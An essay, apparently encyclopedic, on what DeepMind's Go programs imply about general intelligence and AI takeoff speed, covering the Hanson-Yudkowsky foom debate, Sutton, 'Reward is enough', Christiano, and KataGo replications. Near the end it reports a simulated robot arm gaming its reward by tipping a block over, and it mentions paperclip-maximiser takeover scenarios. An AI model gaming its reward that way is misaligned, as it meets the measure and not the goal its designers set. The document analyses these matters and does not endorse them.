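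In *How big a deal is this?*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, one commenter objected that the January argument proves too much. When programs first beat professionals at checkers and chess, people could have argued that searching huge numbers of possibilities was the foundation of intelligence and that AGI only needed better rules of thumb. They could have added that Go players have the same kind of cortex as chess players, yet the chess programs' methods didn't work on Go.

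Another commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky seemed impressed by AlphaGo's methods rather than its results. This is a reasonable defence, and later events support it, since AlphaGo's approach also worked for chess and shogi, while Deep Blue's never carried over to Go.

A bigger problem is that a machine may not have to play Go the way people do. People use a general-purpose brain for Go because it's the only brain they have. They use the same brain for arithmetic, yet a pocket calculator can do arithmetic without being close to general intelligence. AlphaGo supports Yudkowsky's conclusion only to the extent that such a program would have been less likely if human intelligence were very complicated. In his post, he gives a reason to think so, which is that Go had resisted simpler techniques for decades. But Go may still need only a kind of pattern recognition that makes up a small part of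 human thought.

### Brundage's condition

Yudkowsky wrote that he had already said, but only in private conversation, that a neural network playing Go sharply above trend would be a warning sign. Nobody else can check exactly what he said. Brundage published his conditions in March 2016, before the Lee Sedol match, so anyone can compare them with what happened.

Brundage had said that two results should raise people's estimates of generality: success through self-play alone and superhuman play in other games. AlphaGo Zero provided the first result 19 months later, and AlphaZero provided the second result two months after that.

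A result is equally strong evidence whether or not anyone predicted it, but saying in advance what it would mean stops people from choosing the interpretation afterwards. The AlphaZero results have many features, and it's easy to pick the ones that suit a particular view. A believer in general learning can emphasise that the program learned without human games, while a sceptic can emphasise that it was given the exact rules. If self-play had failed, the believer could have said that Go was an unfair test. Someone who would have claimed support from either outcome isn't really guided by the evidence. Brundage had committed to one interpretation of success before he knew the outcome.

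Brundage's condition was an imperfect test. It had no deadline, so it could come true but could never clearly fail. It was also an informed guess, because Hassabis had said at AAAI that DeepMind intended to try training with self-play alone. Brundage didn't say how much anyone should raise their estimates.

The condition was also about methods. Brundage described the successes up to that point as "general approaches for building narrow systems". He thought that a general system would also need transfer learning, the use of what a system learned on one task to do another. He wrote that transfer learning had not yet had its AlphaGo moment. AlphaZero didn't provide one, because it used a separate network for each game.

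The computer scientist Scott Aaronson changed his mind after the fact. He wrote on his blog that a decade earlier it had been far from obvious that deep learning and reinforcement learning would work so well on so many problems just by using faster computers and more data. One of his examples was beating all humans at Go without training on human games. He thought intellectual honesty required him to take AI risk more seriously as a result. Aaronson was moving away from his earlier opinion, so he can't be accused of reading the results to suit it. But Go was only one item on his list, and he doesn't say how much it contributed to the change.

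### The Bitter Lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, co-author of a standard textbook on reinforcement learning, argues that computer Go also fits a longer pattern. Over 70 years of AI research, he writes, general methods that can use more computing power have been the most effective by a large margin.

His explanation is that computing power keeps getting exponentially cheaper. Researchers who treat it as fixed can only improve a program by adding human knowledge, which works over the length of a typical project. But over a slightly longer period, much more computing power becomes available, and methods that can use it overtake those that rely on human knowledge.

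Sutton gives examples from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In Go, researchers put enormous effort into using human knowledge to avoid search, and got much better results once they used search and learning on a large scale.

Rich Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" argues that search and learning are the two techniques that seem to keep improving however much computing power is added. AlphaZero consists almost entirely of these two. Sutton also argues that the contents of minds are too complex for anyone to write down, so researchers should build in only methods for discovering things. He would leave out symmetries, for example. AlphaZero left them out, and in that case extra computation replaced the knowledge.

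Hassabis and Yudkowsky use Deep Blue as an example of narrow AI, but Sutton uses it as an early case of his lesson, because its massive search beat the approach of researchers who wanted programs to understand chess. Deep Blue combined a general technique, search, with a hand-tuned formula, so both descriptions are partly right. Sutton calls a method general if it keeps getting better with more computing power, while Hassabis calls it general if it carries over to other tasks. AlphaZero met both standards, at least in board games, while Deep Blue mostly met the first.

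DeepMind's results support only part of Sutton's argument. He claims that human knowledge eventually holds progress back, but most of the improvement after the Lee Sedol match came while AlphaGo still used human games and hand-made features, so it's not clear that these did much harm. Sutton's essay also discusses only cases that fit his argument. To judge how reliable his lesson is, we would also need to count the projects that left out human knowledge, added computing power and failed.

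### Reward is enough

Sutton and three other DeepMind researchers proposed the most ambitious version of the view in *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021). They hypothesised that intelligence and all its abilities can be "understood as subserving the maximisation of reward" by an agent acting in an environment. Abilities such as perception, memory and language would then exist because they help an agent get more reward.

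"Reward Is Enough" gives the example of a squirrel that acts to reduce its hunger. The squirrel needs perception to identify good nuts, memory to find the ones it has buried, and some social intelligence to mislead other squirrels about where the nuts are. It has one goal, but its environment is so complicated that pursuing that goal takes many abilities.

"Reward Is Enough" uses AlphaZero as its main example from AI. Earlier researchers had treated openings, local fights and endgames in Go as separate problems, and had struggled to combine the solutions. AlphaZero learned all these skills together from a single reward, the result of the game. It also learned skills that nobody had managed to define properly, such as balancing influence against territory. The same algorithm learned different skills in chess because winning at chess requires different skills.

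From this, Silver and his co-authors conjecture that a powerful agent that learns by trial and error would develop general intelligence if its environment were rich enough. They also think the choice of reward may not matter much. An agent rewarded for collecting round pebbles might have to learn about tides, use vehicles, persuade people to help and even start a company.

The example from Go supports the idea that one simple reward can produce many skills, though all of them are skills that Go requires. The conjecture depends on what happens in far richer environments, which the board-game results don't test. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that their examples are much narrower than the environments animals face. They also offer no guarantee about how much an agent can learn from a given amount of experience (its sample efficiency).

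An agent in the real world can't play millions of games overnight, which leaves a large gap in the argument. In the LessWrong thread *How big a deal is this?*, a commenter who saw AlphaGo as a sign of approaching AGI argued that people need a lot of data too, and estimated that a 30-year-old Asian professional has played Go for perhaps 40,000 hours. At one hour per game, that would be 40,000 games, while AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million in its first run, more than 100 times as many.

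TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) objects that the hypothesis is so vague that it means almost nothing, and that its proponents mostly repeat that known solutions are consistent with it. The objection has some merit. Engineers can produce practically any behaviour by designing a reward for it, so saying that a behaviour maximises some reward isn't informative. Silver and his co-authors recognise this and make a stronger claim, that broad abilities will arise from many different simple rewards. That claim could be false, but it would be hard to refute in practice, because whenever an agent failed to become intelligent, a defender could say that the environment wasn't rich enough or the agent wasn't powerful enough.

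### Whether a single number can express every goal

*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021), the main published reply to *Reward is enough*, accepts that reward matters but rejects the idea that it can be a single number. It argues that intelligent agents usually have several conflicting objectives. An animal has to eat, drink and avoid pain, and a self-driving car has to be safe, fast and economical. The paper proposes giving an agent a separate reward for each objective.

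Silver and his co-authors had anticipated this by noting that one number can represent a weighted combination of objectives. Vamplew and colleagues answer that weighted sums can miss good compromises. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a car can follow one of three plans:

| Plan | Safety | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10 |
| C | 4 | 4 |

If safety has weight w and speed has weight 1 − w, plan A scores 10w, plan B scores 10(1 − w) and plan C always scores 4. Whatever w is, either A or B scores at least 5, so no choice of weights selects C, even though many passengers would prefer it to a car that's fast but dangerous or safe but barely moves.

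An engineer could solve the problem in this example by rewarding the lower of the two scores, which is still a single number. But Vamplew and colleagues point out that some preferences can't be reduced to one number. Their example is a lexicographic ordering, in which one objective always comes first and the other only breaks ties.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly which preferences a single reward can express. Two of the four researchers were at Google DeepMind. Their paper concerns an older hypothesis of Sutton's, that maximising a sum of rewards can express any goal. It isn't a direct reply to Vamplew and colleagues, but it covers the case of multiple objectives.

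They imagine an agent comparing possible histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and gambles between them. They prove that a reward which depends only on the latest step can express the agent's preferences if and only if those preferences meet five conditions:

1. The agent can compare any two options, though it may be indifferent between them.
2. If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
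3. Mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, doesn't change which one it prefers.
4. If B lies between A and C in its preferences, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
5. Putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by a fixed factor, which depends only on that step.

When all five hold, the value of a history can be calculated one step at a time:

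u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h)

Here t is the first step and h is the rest of the history. The function u gives the value of a history, r(t) is the reward for the first step, and γ(t) is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that determines how much the rest counts.

A strict safety-first rule breaks the fourth condition. Let A be a fast, safe trip, B a slow, safe trip and C an accident. The condition requires some chance of an accident small enough that a passenger would find the gamble between A and C as good as B. A passenger who puts safety absolutely first would refuse the gamble at any chance above zero, but would strictly prefer A to B at zero, so no chance makes the gamble and B equally good. Bowling and colleagues note that several rewards can express more preferences than one, but that using them breaks at least one condition.

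Their result doesn't establish whether the conditions are reasonable for every goal. Most people accept small risks to save time, so the safety-first passenger is unusual. A designer might still want a machine to follow that passenger's rule, and one reward would not be enough for that machine.

Vamplew and colleagues also have practical objections that the theorem doesn't address. They argue that an agent that has only seen one combined number can't easily adapt when its goals change, and that it's very difficult to design one number that captures everything people care about. They find the pebble example alarming rather than encouraging. It reminds them of the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine enslaves humanity and uses up all available resources to make paperclips.

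However, this dispute changes little about AlphaZero's value as evidence. Vamplew and colleagues accept that a game like Go may have a single clear objective, and they want to build general AI by maximising several rewards instead of one. Their objection would affect how engineers specify goals, and perhaps which abilities an agent develops, but it doesn't show that learning from reward will stop working outside board games.

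### What the view predicts

If DeepMind's claim about its method is right, engineers should be able to apply the combination of search, self-play and training to problems other than board games without much redesign. The claim would be hard to defend if each new field took years of specialist work, or if the method failed wherever there was no exact simulator or clear winner.

In Sutton's version of this view, as computing power grows, programs built with less human knowledge will overtake programs built with more in one field after another. A field in which extra computing power stopped helping while expert knowledge kept improving programs would be evidence against his version.

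Yudkowsky's version predicts that fairly simple learning algorithms will have further surprising successes on tasks that seemed to require human understanding, and that programming will likely be an early one. He set no date. He also didn't commit to reinforcement learning or self-play, so success with a different kind of training would still support his conclusion.

*Reward is enough* conjectures more specifically that an agent learning by trial and error in a rich environment will develop broad abilities, and that many different rewards will lead to similar ones. Silver and his co-authors also expected learning from a fixed collection of human data to fall short, because it mostly solves problems already solved in the data. As they put it, a large dataset of squirrels collecting nuts is unlikely to show how to build a nut harvester. A system that gained broad abilities mainly by imitating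 human text would therefore fit Yudkowsky's prediction but fit theirs poorly, unless it proved unable to go beyond what people had already written.

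## The dispute over whether the results favoured a fast takeoff

Yudkowsky thought the Go results were evidence about the speed of takeoff as well as about how general deep learning is. He and Hanson had been arguing since 2008 about "foom", their word for a takeoff so fast that one AI project outgrows the rest of the world. They returned to the argument in March 2016, during the Lee Sedol match, and in October 2017, after DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero. Paul Christiano later offered a third explanation of the Go results.

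### The 2008 debate

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the blog posts from Hanson and Yudkowsky's original argument. Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, whose tools are unusually good at improving one another. UberTool plans to keep its improvements secret until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

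The closest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, whose team invented the computer mouse and pioneered hypertext. Engelbart saw in 1962 that people could use computer tools to build better ones, and he led a skilled team that spent years doing this. In the early 1970s he lost most of his funding and the team dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that useful tools need "thousands of small insights" as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. He expected AI to develop in the same way, with many firms supplying each other with parts.

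Yudkowsky expected insight to count for much more, especially once an AI could improve its own design. One of his arguments was that humans seem to have a better brain design than chimpanzees, and that this made an enormous difference. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, he later recalled Hanson replying that this looked like a one-time gain from being able to accumulate culture.

Hanson listed factors that affect how far one competitor pulls ahead of the others with any new product. The gap tends to be large when quality depends on a few crucial choices, and small when information leaks to competitors or when firms need each other's inputs. Yudkowsky accepted the list and added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output makes that competitor stronger. He thought recursivity explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart's team had not.

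### Yudkowsky's claims during the Lee Sedol match

Yudkowsky wrote *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* (2016) after AlphaGo had won two games against Lee. Much of the post uses AlphaGo's moves to illustrate ideas about AI alignment, but he makes his case about takeoff in the last part.

His main claim was that one company with a big insight had jumped far ahead of everyone else. As far as he knew, DeepMind had not worked with any of the companies that sold Go programs, and it had used few of the detailed tweaks behind the best open-source ones. In 2008 he had pointed out that AI companies weren't trading components with each other. By his account, Hanson replied that AI was still terrible and that trade would start as it improved. By 2016 AI had improved, and DeepMind still didn't need to trade.

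This is mostly right about AlphaGo, but DeepMind got a lot from other people's work. AlphaGo's tree search came from a decade of public research on computer Go, and its fast rollout policy relied on hand-made features. DeepMind didn't buy any of this because it was free. Hanson's list had covered that possibility under information leaks, so the absence of trade doesn't show that DeepMind could have done without a wider community. The basic idea wasn't unique to DeepMind either, since Facebook was also working on a Go program with neural networks, called Darkforest. However, AlphaGo was much stronger than any other program.

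Yudkowsky also pointed out how quickly AlphaGo had improved in the five months between its games against Fan Hui and its match against Lee. The AI researcher Andrew Ng had compared worrying about AGI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Yudkowsky joked that Mars had gone from its first human arrival to overpopulation in those five months. He expected more general algorithms to follow the same pattern, with an exciting early result leading a company to add many more researchers and much more computing power.

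Yudkowsky's other claim was that the range of human-level skill is narrow, so a program is likely to cross it quickly. DeepMind had set the match date in advance, so it would have been a coincidence if the program had been almost exactly as good as Lee that day. Yudkowsky said that a close match would surprise him more than either player winning four or five games. He added that AIs had been roughly as good as the best humans at Go for about a week in late January.

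AlphaGo then lost the fourth game, and Yudkowsky added a note to his post saying that the loss partly invalidated it. He suggested that AlphaGo was "superhuman with bugs", and that the period in which a human can still find and exploit a program's flaws may be longer than he had thought. A reader of Hanson's blog objected that nothing suggested a bug. The reader thought that Lee had played better in that game, and that AlphaGo was somewhat better than him overall, but not by a lot.

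The 4–1 score alone can't settle how much stronger AlphaGo was than Lee Sedol. Assuming the games were independent, AlphaGo's chance of winning exactly four of the five was 16% if the players were equally strong, 33% if it had a 90% chance of winning each game, and 5% if it had a 99% chance. The result therefore fits a solid lead better than an overwhelming one, although an overwhelmingly strong player with a hidden flaw could also produce it.

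The later matches give a better idea of the band's width. AlphaGo lost two informal games to Fan Hui, who was well below the world's best, and about 15 months later it had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals. That's much longer than a week, but short compared with the decades that Go programs had spent below professional level.

### Hanson's comparison with products and nations

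Hanson replied that a small, secretive team can often make a big improvement to a single product. Even there, big improvements are rare, and most of the value comes from many small ones that people discover through practice. A nation's economy combines the products of many teams, so a single innovation matters much less to it, which is why nations grow much more steadily than firms.

He then asked which of these an AGI would resemble. He defined AGI as software with roughly human competence at almost all the mental tasks that matter to an economy, so its scope is closer to a nation's than a product's. A Go program has the scope of an ordinary software product. Even if a small team made AlphaGo and its progress came in big jumps, that did not clearly depart from the usual pattern in software. If AGI followed the pattern too, many teams in many firms would develop it and share a lot, and none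 would be very far ahead.

Hanson did not rule out foom. He thought Yudkowsky's argument required AI to be unlike other software, with small teams producing innovations that were unusually large and unusually general. He asked for a formal dataset of software projects that showed such a difference. People could then use it to estimate the chance that a single team would end up with most of the power of AGI.

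One reader mentioned a small amount of data of this kind from the board game Arimaa, in which a program had recently beaten the best human players. The program had gained about 400 Elo points in its final year. According to the reader, a couple of changes had added about 80 points each, a few had added 25 to 35, and many small ones had added the rest. Hanson would expect that distribution. AlphaGo Zero looks different, because two changes to its network added about 600 points each. Two board games can't replace the dataset Hanson asked for.

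Hanson's argument depends heavily on the comparison with a nation. One problem is that a single human brain can learn nearly any of the tasks in his definition, and evolution didn't assemble the brain from the products of thousands of firms. If there is a compact way to build something that learns this well, a small team might find it. Hanson could answer that no person does all those tasks, and that even one job takes years of training in skills that other people worked out.

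Another reader objected to measuring AI by economic scope. An agent might be able to take over the world without being able to make any consumer goods, and a rich country may be unable to defeat a small army. If this is right, a dangerous system could be much narrower than Hanson's AGI. The objection weakens Hanson's definition, but it doesn't make AlphaGo better evidence for foom, because a Go program isn't that kind of system either.

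### Yudkowsky's argument from AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017 Yudkowsky argued that AlphaGo Zero counted against Hanson's position more clearly than AlphaGo had. He understood Hanson to believe that accumulated knowledge protects the world from sudden gains by one AI, since any newcomer has to acquire that knowledge first. AlphaGo Zero used none of the Go knowledge humans had accumulated over centuries, and it played better than the versions that did. Yudkowsky had said in the 2008 debate that "human intelligence is crap and our accumulated skills are crap", and he thought Go had now confirmed this.

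He also thought AlphaGo Zero was too simple to fit Hanson's view that adapting AI to a new field takes many components from many companies. He wrote that if nobody else could build such a program, the reason must be Google's special chips, DeepMind's expertise in using published ideas, or both.

The speed of the progress impressed Yudkowsky most. Within two years, Go programs had gone from never having come close to beating a professional to being far stronger than any human. In 2008 he had based most of his case for foom on AIs that improve their own design. People had designed every new version of the Go programs, yet progress had still been extremely fast. He admitted he had lost money betting against the speed of AlphaGo's progress, because reality had turned out more extreme than his own position.

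The claim about discarded knowledge is true, but most of the improvement after the Lee match came while the program still used that knowledge.

A more serious difficulty is that everything anyone knows about Go follows from the rules, so a program can rediscover it by playing. Most useful knowledge, such as which customers pay late or which drugs cause liver damage, can't be learned without data from the world. Yudkowsky expected this reply and answered that humans had needed centuries to learn what AlphaGo Zero learned in three days, even though they had the same information. If safety depends on facts about the world being slow to learn even for a very fast thinker, he wanted people to state that assumption openly and watch for evidence against it.

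His answer is somewhat persuasive, since it suggests that people are slow to draw conclusions from what they already know. But three days is a misleading measure of speed, because AlphaGo Zero played millions of games in that time. It could do so only because a computer can simulate Go as fast as its hardware allows. A system that had to wait for clinical trial results would lose most of that advantage.

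### Hanson's reply and the objection about weak evidence

Hanson answered that the important question was how fast one system's abilities could grow relative to the whole world's, across a range of tasks as broad as the economy. AI had often progressed quickly in narrow fields, but he thought its average progress across all fields had been slow. He estimated that human-level AI might take centuries at past rates.

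He described AlphaGo Zero as one more simple, general tool like the many that computer science already had. Sorting algorithms order lists far better than people can, and linear regression, which fits a straight line to data, makes superhuman predictions from basic matrix arithmetic. None of these tools had brought AGI close. In his experience, programmers solve most problems by combining many simple tools in complicated ways, and their main difficulty is managing the complexity. He thought AGI would need complicated combinations too, so even a team that found the last missing tool would not get far ahead of everyone else.

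Several readers on LessWrong thought this was too defensive. One agreed that AlphaGo Zero was only weak evidence for Yudkowsky's view, but complained that Hanson was treating it as no evidence at all. Hanson replied that he was treating it as the difference between having N simple general tools and having N+1.

He explained the reply with an analogy to terrorism. A big attack is some evidence that attacks are becoming more frequent, but each day without one is slight evidence that they are becoming rarer. Over a long period, the two kinds of evidence may cancel out.

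Suppose, for example, that view A expects a major new tool every two years on average, and view B expects one every four years. Each new tool then doubles the odds in favour of A. A year with no new tool has a 61% chance under A and a 78% chance under B, so it multiplies the odds by about 0.78. After two years and nine months without another tool, the odds are back where they started. Hanson is therefore right that a new tool shouldn't change much for someone who has also been counting the years without one.

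But the result depends on what counts as a new tool. One reader said AlphaGo Zero was more like a third or fourth data point, because similar networks had already transformed image recognition and learned to play Atari games. With the same invented rates, three new tools in five years would multiply the odds for A by about 2.3. Hanson could object that these were three uses of one tool, deep learning, in which case the odds for A would fall.

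Counting tools also treats them all as equally important. A reader argued that AlphaGo Zero's method gave a bigger advantage on a wider range of tasks than earlier tools had. Hanson disagreed, and regression, an earlier tool, does have a very wide range of uses. But another reader pointed out that chess and Go programs used to combine many complicated parts, and that AlphaGo Zero's single method had replaced most of them. Hanson expected such combinations to remain necessary, so their replacement is better evidence against him than the arrival of a new tool.

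One reader who leaned towards Hanson named two findings that would move them some way towards Yudkowsky: a scientific consensus that the human brain is simple and uniform in design, and long-run data showing AI systems becoming more capable without becoming more complex. AlphaGo Zero fitted such a trend, but the reader didn't think a single case meant much. Hanson similarly proposed looking at how complex strong, broad systems are, starting with the brain.

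Applying this test requires deciding where to look for the complexity. One reader noted that a network before training is very different from the same network after millions of games. AlphaGo Zero's learning procedure is short, but the trained network contains millions of numbers that no person wrote. Hanson may be right that capable systems always contain a lot of detail. But if training can supply that detail, one laboratory might be able to build AGI alone, whereas it would take a large part of the software industry if people had to write it.

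### Christiano on innovations and industries

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, defended a slow takeoff without relying on Hanson's claims about complexity. He argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse AGI first, and that this system would already transform the world. By a slow takeoff he meant that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year, which would still be very fast by historical standards. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes him as having taken over the gradualist side of the debate from Hanson.

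In September 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed the Go results at length in an online chat. Christiano accepted that the programs were years ahead of trend. He thought this was possible because people had invested so little in computer Go before DeepMind arrived, and a rich company can make many years of progress at once in such a neglected field. The first AlphaGo had taken much more engineering effort than any earlier Go program.

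Christiano distinguished between innovations and industries. An innovation may improve on what came before by a large factor, but it usually starts small and has to get much better before it matters to the economy. The Wright brothers' aeroplane, for example, was a breakthrough but had little practical use. As a technology becomes important, more people work on it and the easy improvements run out, so progress comes in smaller steps. Christiano thought deep learning was already becoming this kind of industry, so big jumps would get rarer as AI approached the level where a jump could be dangerous.

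The best counterexample he could think of was the atomic bomb, and even that took years and tens of billions of dollars. The country that built it accounted for about 35% of the world's spending on munitions.

Yudkowsky objected that people who like smooth graphs can always find an industry with a smooth graph, or choose a measure after the fact that makes a jump look predictable. He also doubted that investors would foresee a big change and spread it out over time, since financial markets often react late and suddenly. His main example of a jump was still the evolution of humans from earlier primates. He said he expected AGI to be different from other technologies.

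AlphaZero allows a rough test of Christiano's explanation because DeepMind applied nearly the same algorithm to several games at about the same time. In chess, which programmers had worked on intensively for decades, AlphaZero led Stockfish by only about 50 to 100 Elo points. In shogi, which had attracted far fewer programmers, it led Elmo by about 400. This pattern fits his explanation, but it has other possible causes. Frequent draws compress the ratings in chess, and the top programs may have been so close to perfect play that they left little room for improvement. Yudkowsky added that DeepMind had aimed for a simpler and more general chess program, not the strongest possible one.

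Yudkowsky and Christiano were closer on timing than the labels "fast" and "slow" suggest. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who took part in the chat, pointed out that Yudkowsky thought the step from subhuman to superhuman AI could take a couple of years if it resembled the scaling up of AlphaGo. Christiano believed roughly the same. He said that if AI's ability to improve AI developed the way AlphaZero had, takeoff would be extremely fast, but he didn't expect such a jump in a field that so many people would be working on by then.

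### How quickly other groups caught up

Foom requires one project to take the lead and keep it. Several groups tried to reproduce DeepMind's Go programs, and their attempts give some evidence about how long such a lead lasts.

Facebook released the code and a trained network for ELF OpenGo on 2 May 2018, less than seven months after DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero. *ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019) describes the program as the first open-source one to show convincingly superhuman play and reports a 20–0 record against top professionals. The Chinese technology company Tencent also published a trained network for PhoenixGo, which *Learning to Play* notes was built on AlphaGo Zero's design.

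Leela Zero reproduced the method without a company behind it. *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020) describes how volunteers donated time on their GPUs, first for Go and then for chess.

The computation required then fell sharply. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) presents KataGo, which also started from random play. Wu worked at the trading firm Jane Street. KataGo became stronger than ELF OpenGo after 19 days of training on about 27 GPUs, and won between 239 and 254 games in each of three 400-game matches against it.

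| Program | Developer | Hardware for self-play | Total computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, Go | DeepMind | 5,000 TPUs | 41 TPU-years according to Wu |
| ELF OpenGo | Facebook | 2,000 GPUs for about two weeks | 74 GPU-years |
| Leela Zero | Volunteers | Donated GPUs over several years | At least 10 times KataGo's at similar strength, by Wu's rough estimate |
| KataGo, first main run | Wu | About 27 GPUs for 19 days | 1.4 GPU-years |

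The figure for AlphaZero is doubtful, because 5,000 TPUs running for the 13 days given in the *Science* paper is about 178 TPU-years. TPUs and GPUs also differ in speed. The comparison between KataGo and ELF OpenGo is more reliable because both used the same model of GPU, and it gives a roughly 50-fold reduction.

Wu also measured where the savings came from by training versions of KataGo for about two days, each with one feature missing. The table shows how many times longer training took to reach the same strength without each feature.

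| Feature | Specific to Go? | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Varying the amount of search from move to move | No | 1.37 |
| Forcing some exploration, then removing it from the training target | No | 1.25 |
| Letting the network combine information from the whole board | No | 1.60 |
| Predicting the opponent's next move | No | 1.30 |
| Predicting the final score and who will own each point | Yes | 1.65 |
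| Go-specific inputs and shortcuts at the end of the game | Yes | 1.55 |

The first of these solves a problem in AlphaZero's training. A longer search gives the network better moves to imitate, but it also means fewer games, and each game gives the network only one result from which to learn to predict the winner. KataGo at first used 600 simulations on a quarter of its moves and 100 on the rest, and trained only on the moves with 600. This averaged 225 simulations per move, so with the same computation it could play more than twice as many games as a program that always used 600.

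Predicting who will own each point helps because it is hard to tell from a win or loss alone what went wrong. If KataGo loses after misjudging one corner, the ownership forecast shows the error in that corner directly.

Multiplying the factors gives about 3.6 for the general changes and 2.6 for the Go-specific ones, or 9.1 in total. On a logarithmic scale, where multiplied factors add together, the Go-specific changes account for a little over 40% of the measured gain. These numbers are approximate because multiplying the factors assumes that the features work independently. The factors also don't explain a large part of the 50-fold reduction. Wu suspects that the short test runs understated the benefits, and that differences in engineering account for some of the rest.

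The line between general and game-specific methods isn't sharp either. Predicting ownership only makes sense in games like Go, but Wu suggests more broadly that it helps to predict the parts of a result as well as the result itself. Conversely, *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) takes KataGo as its closest model for saving computation, but warns that the usefulness of its methods depends on the game.

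KataGo's special inputs were hand-made features of the kind AlphaGo Zero had discarded, such as whether a ladder would capture a group of stones. Since these inputs still made learning faster, Wu concluded that AlphaZero had not made them obsolete. Human knowledge of Go was therefore no longer needed to reach superhuman strength, though it was still useful. The effect on a two-day run doesn't show that the inputs would raise the final level of play.

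Yudkowsky had suggested that special chips or rare expertise might keep others from building an AlphaGo Zero, but neither did for long. Facebook used ordinary GPUs, and KataGo needed few enough of them for a small company to afford. Wu also developed KataGo much as Hanson had described in 2008. He took the idea of predicting the opponent's reply from Darkforest and other ideas from Leela Zero and a program called SAI, and he drew on earlier research for the ownership forecasts. Leela Zero had trained partly on games from ELF OpenGo's networks. Nobody paid for any of these parts, but the projects clearly improved by sharing them.

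In 2016, a reader of Hanson's blog had argued from this possibility that if AlphaGo designed houses instead of playing Go, customers would pay no more for it than the cost of building their own system. Cheap copies would then keep its owner from earning a fortune. By 2019, building such a system for Go took 1.4 GPU-years, at least for a developer who could start from others' published work.

Training the strongest Go programs still took a lot of computation. According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), the latest KataGo networks had taken over 15,000 GPU-days to train, about 29 times as much as KataGo's first main run. More efficient methods let small groups match the earlier leading programs, but a developer with more hardware could use the same methods to build stronger ones.

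The replications are weaker evidence about a real race for AGI, because DeepMind had published its method in detail and, after AlphaZero, was no longer trying to make the strongest Go program. The other groups therefore had a fixed level of play to match. A laboratory that wanted to keep its lead would publish less and continue improving its system. Even a seven-month lead could be decisive if a system improved as quickly as AlphaGo Zero did in its first three days.

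## The view that the results depended on the narrow setting of board games

Hanson called AlphaGo Zero one more useful tool, but he said little about why it worked so well on Go. Other critics were more specific. Some thought that Go was an unusually easy setting for this kind of learning, or that DeepMind had built more into its programs than it admitted. Others pointed out that each program could play only one game and needed far more practice than any person gets. These objections don't depend on one another, and some have held up better than others.

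### What the rules of Go do for the algorithm

Andrej Karpathy, a deep learning researcher, listed the convenient properties of Go in *AlphaGo, in context*, an essay published just after the May 2017 match against Ke Jie. The game is deterministic and fully observed, and players choose from a limited number of separate moves. A computer can simulate it perfectly. Games are short, and the winner is clear and quick to work out, so a program can learn from a huge number of attempts. He also listed the large supply of recorded human games.

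In a fully observed game, where both players can see everything that matters, every position has a definite value under perfect play. Silver and colleagues start their 2016 paper from this fact, and the value network only has to approximate that value. In poker, the best bet depends on the cards a player can see, the cards the opponent holds, and what the opponent will infer from the bet. Noam Brown, one of the two creators of the poker program Libratus, says in Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018) that most strategic interactions in the real world involve hidden information.

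Go is deterministic, so each move leads to exactly one new position and needs only one branch in the search tree. Dice would make the tree much larger. In backgammon, two dice can produce 21 different rolls, so a full search four rolls ahead has to consider 21^4, or 194,481, sequences of rolls for every sequence of moves.

Board games have a limited number of moves, so the policy network can give each move its own probability and the search can count visits to each. A robot arm with seven joints has ten million possible actions at every instant, even if each joint is limited to ten settings. A search with 1,600 simulations could try only a tiny fraction of them.

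The simulator probably matters most, because both the search and self-play depend on it. Irpan (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, describes a 2014 experiment that compared DQN, DeepMind's Atari algorithm, with ordinary tree search. The search had learned nothing, but it could try out moves on the Atari emulator before choosing one, and it easily got better scores. Irpan admits that the comparison is unfair to DQN, which doesn't look ahead. But AlphaGo Zero had the same advantage as the tree search, because it too could simulate moves before choosing one.

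A slightly inaccurate simulator is much less useful, because its errors build up. If a model predicts each step correctly 99% of the time, and the errors are independent, it has a 55% chance of getting 60 steps in a row right and a 22% chance of getting 150 right. Chelsea Finn, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, told Quanta Magazine that simulations give a robot arm the basic physics but miss the details of how surfaces touch. A robot therefore needs practice in the real world even to screw the cap onto a bottle.

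Short games help because the program learns the result soon after making its moves. AlphaGo Zero labels every position in a game with the final result, including positions where the eventual winner made a bad move. In a much longer game, the result would be weaker evidence about any one decision, and the program would get fewer results in the same time.

A game of Go has a clear winner, and winning is the whole goal, so a program rewarded for winning can't earn the reward in the wrong way. By contrast, Irpan describes a project in which a simulated robot arm had to pick up a red block and stack it on a blue one. The researchers based the reward for lifting on the height of the red block's bottom face, and the program learned to tip the block over, which also raises that face.

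### Which of these conditions the method needs

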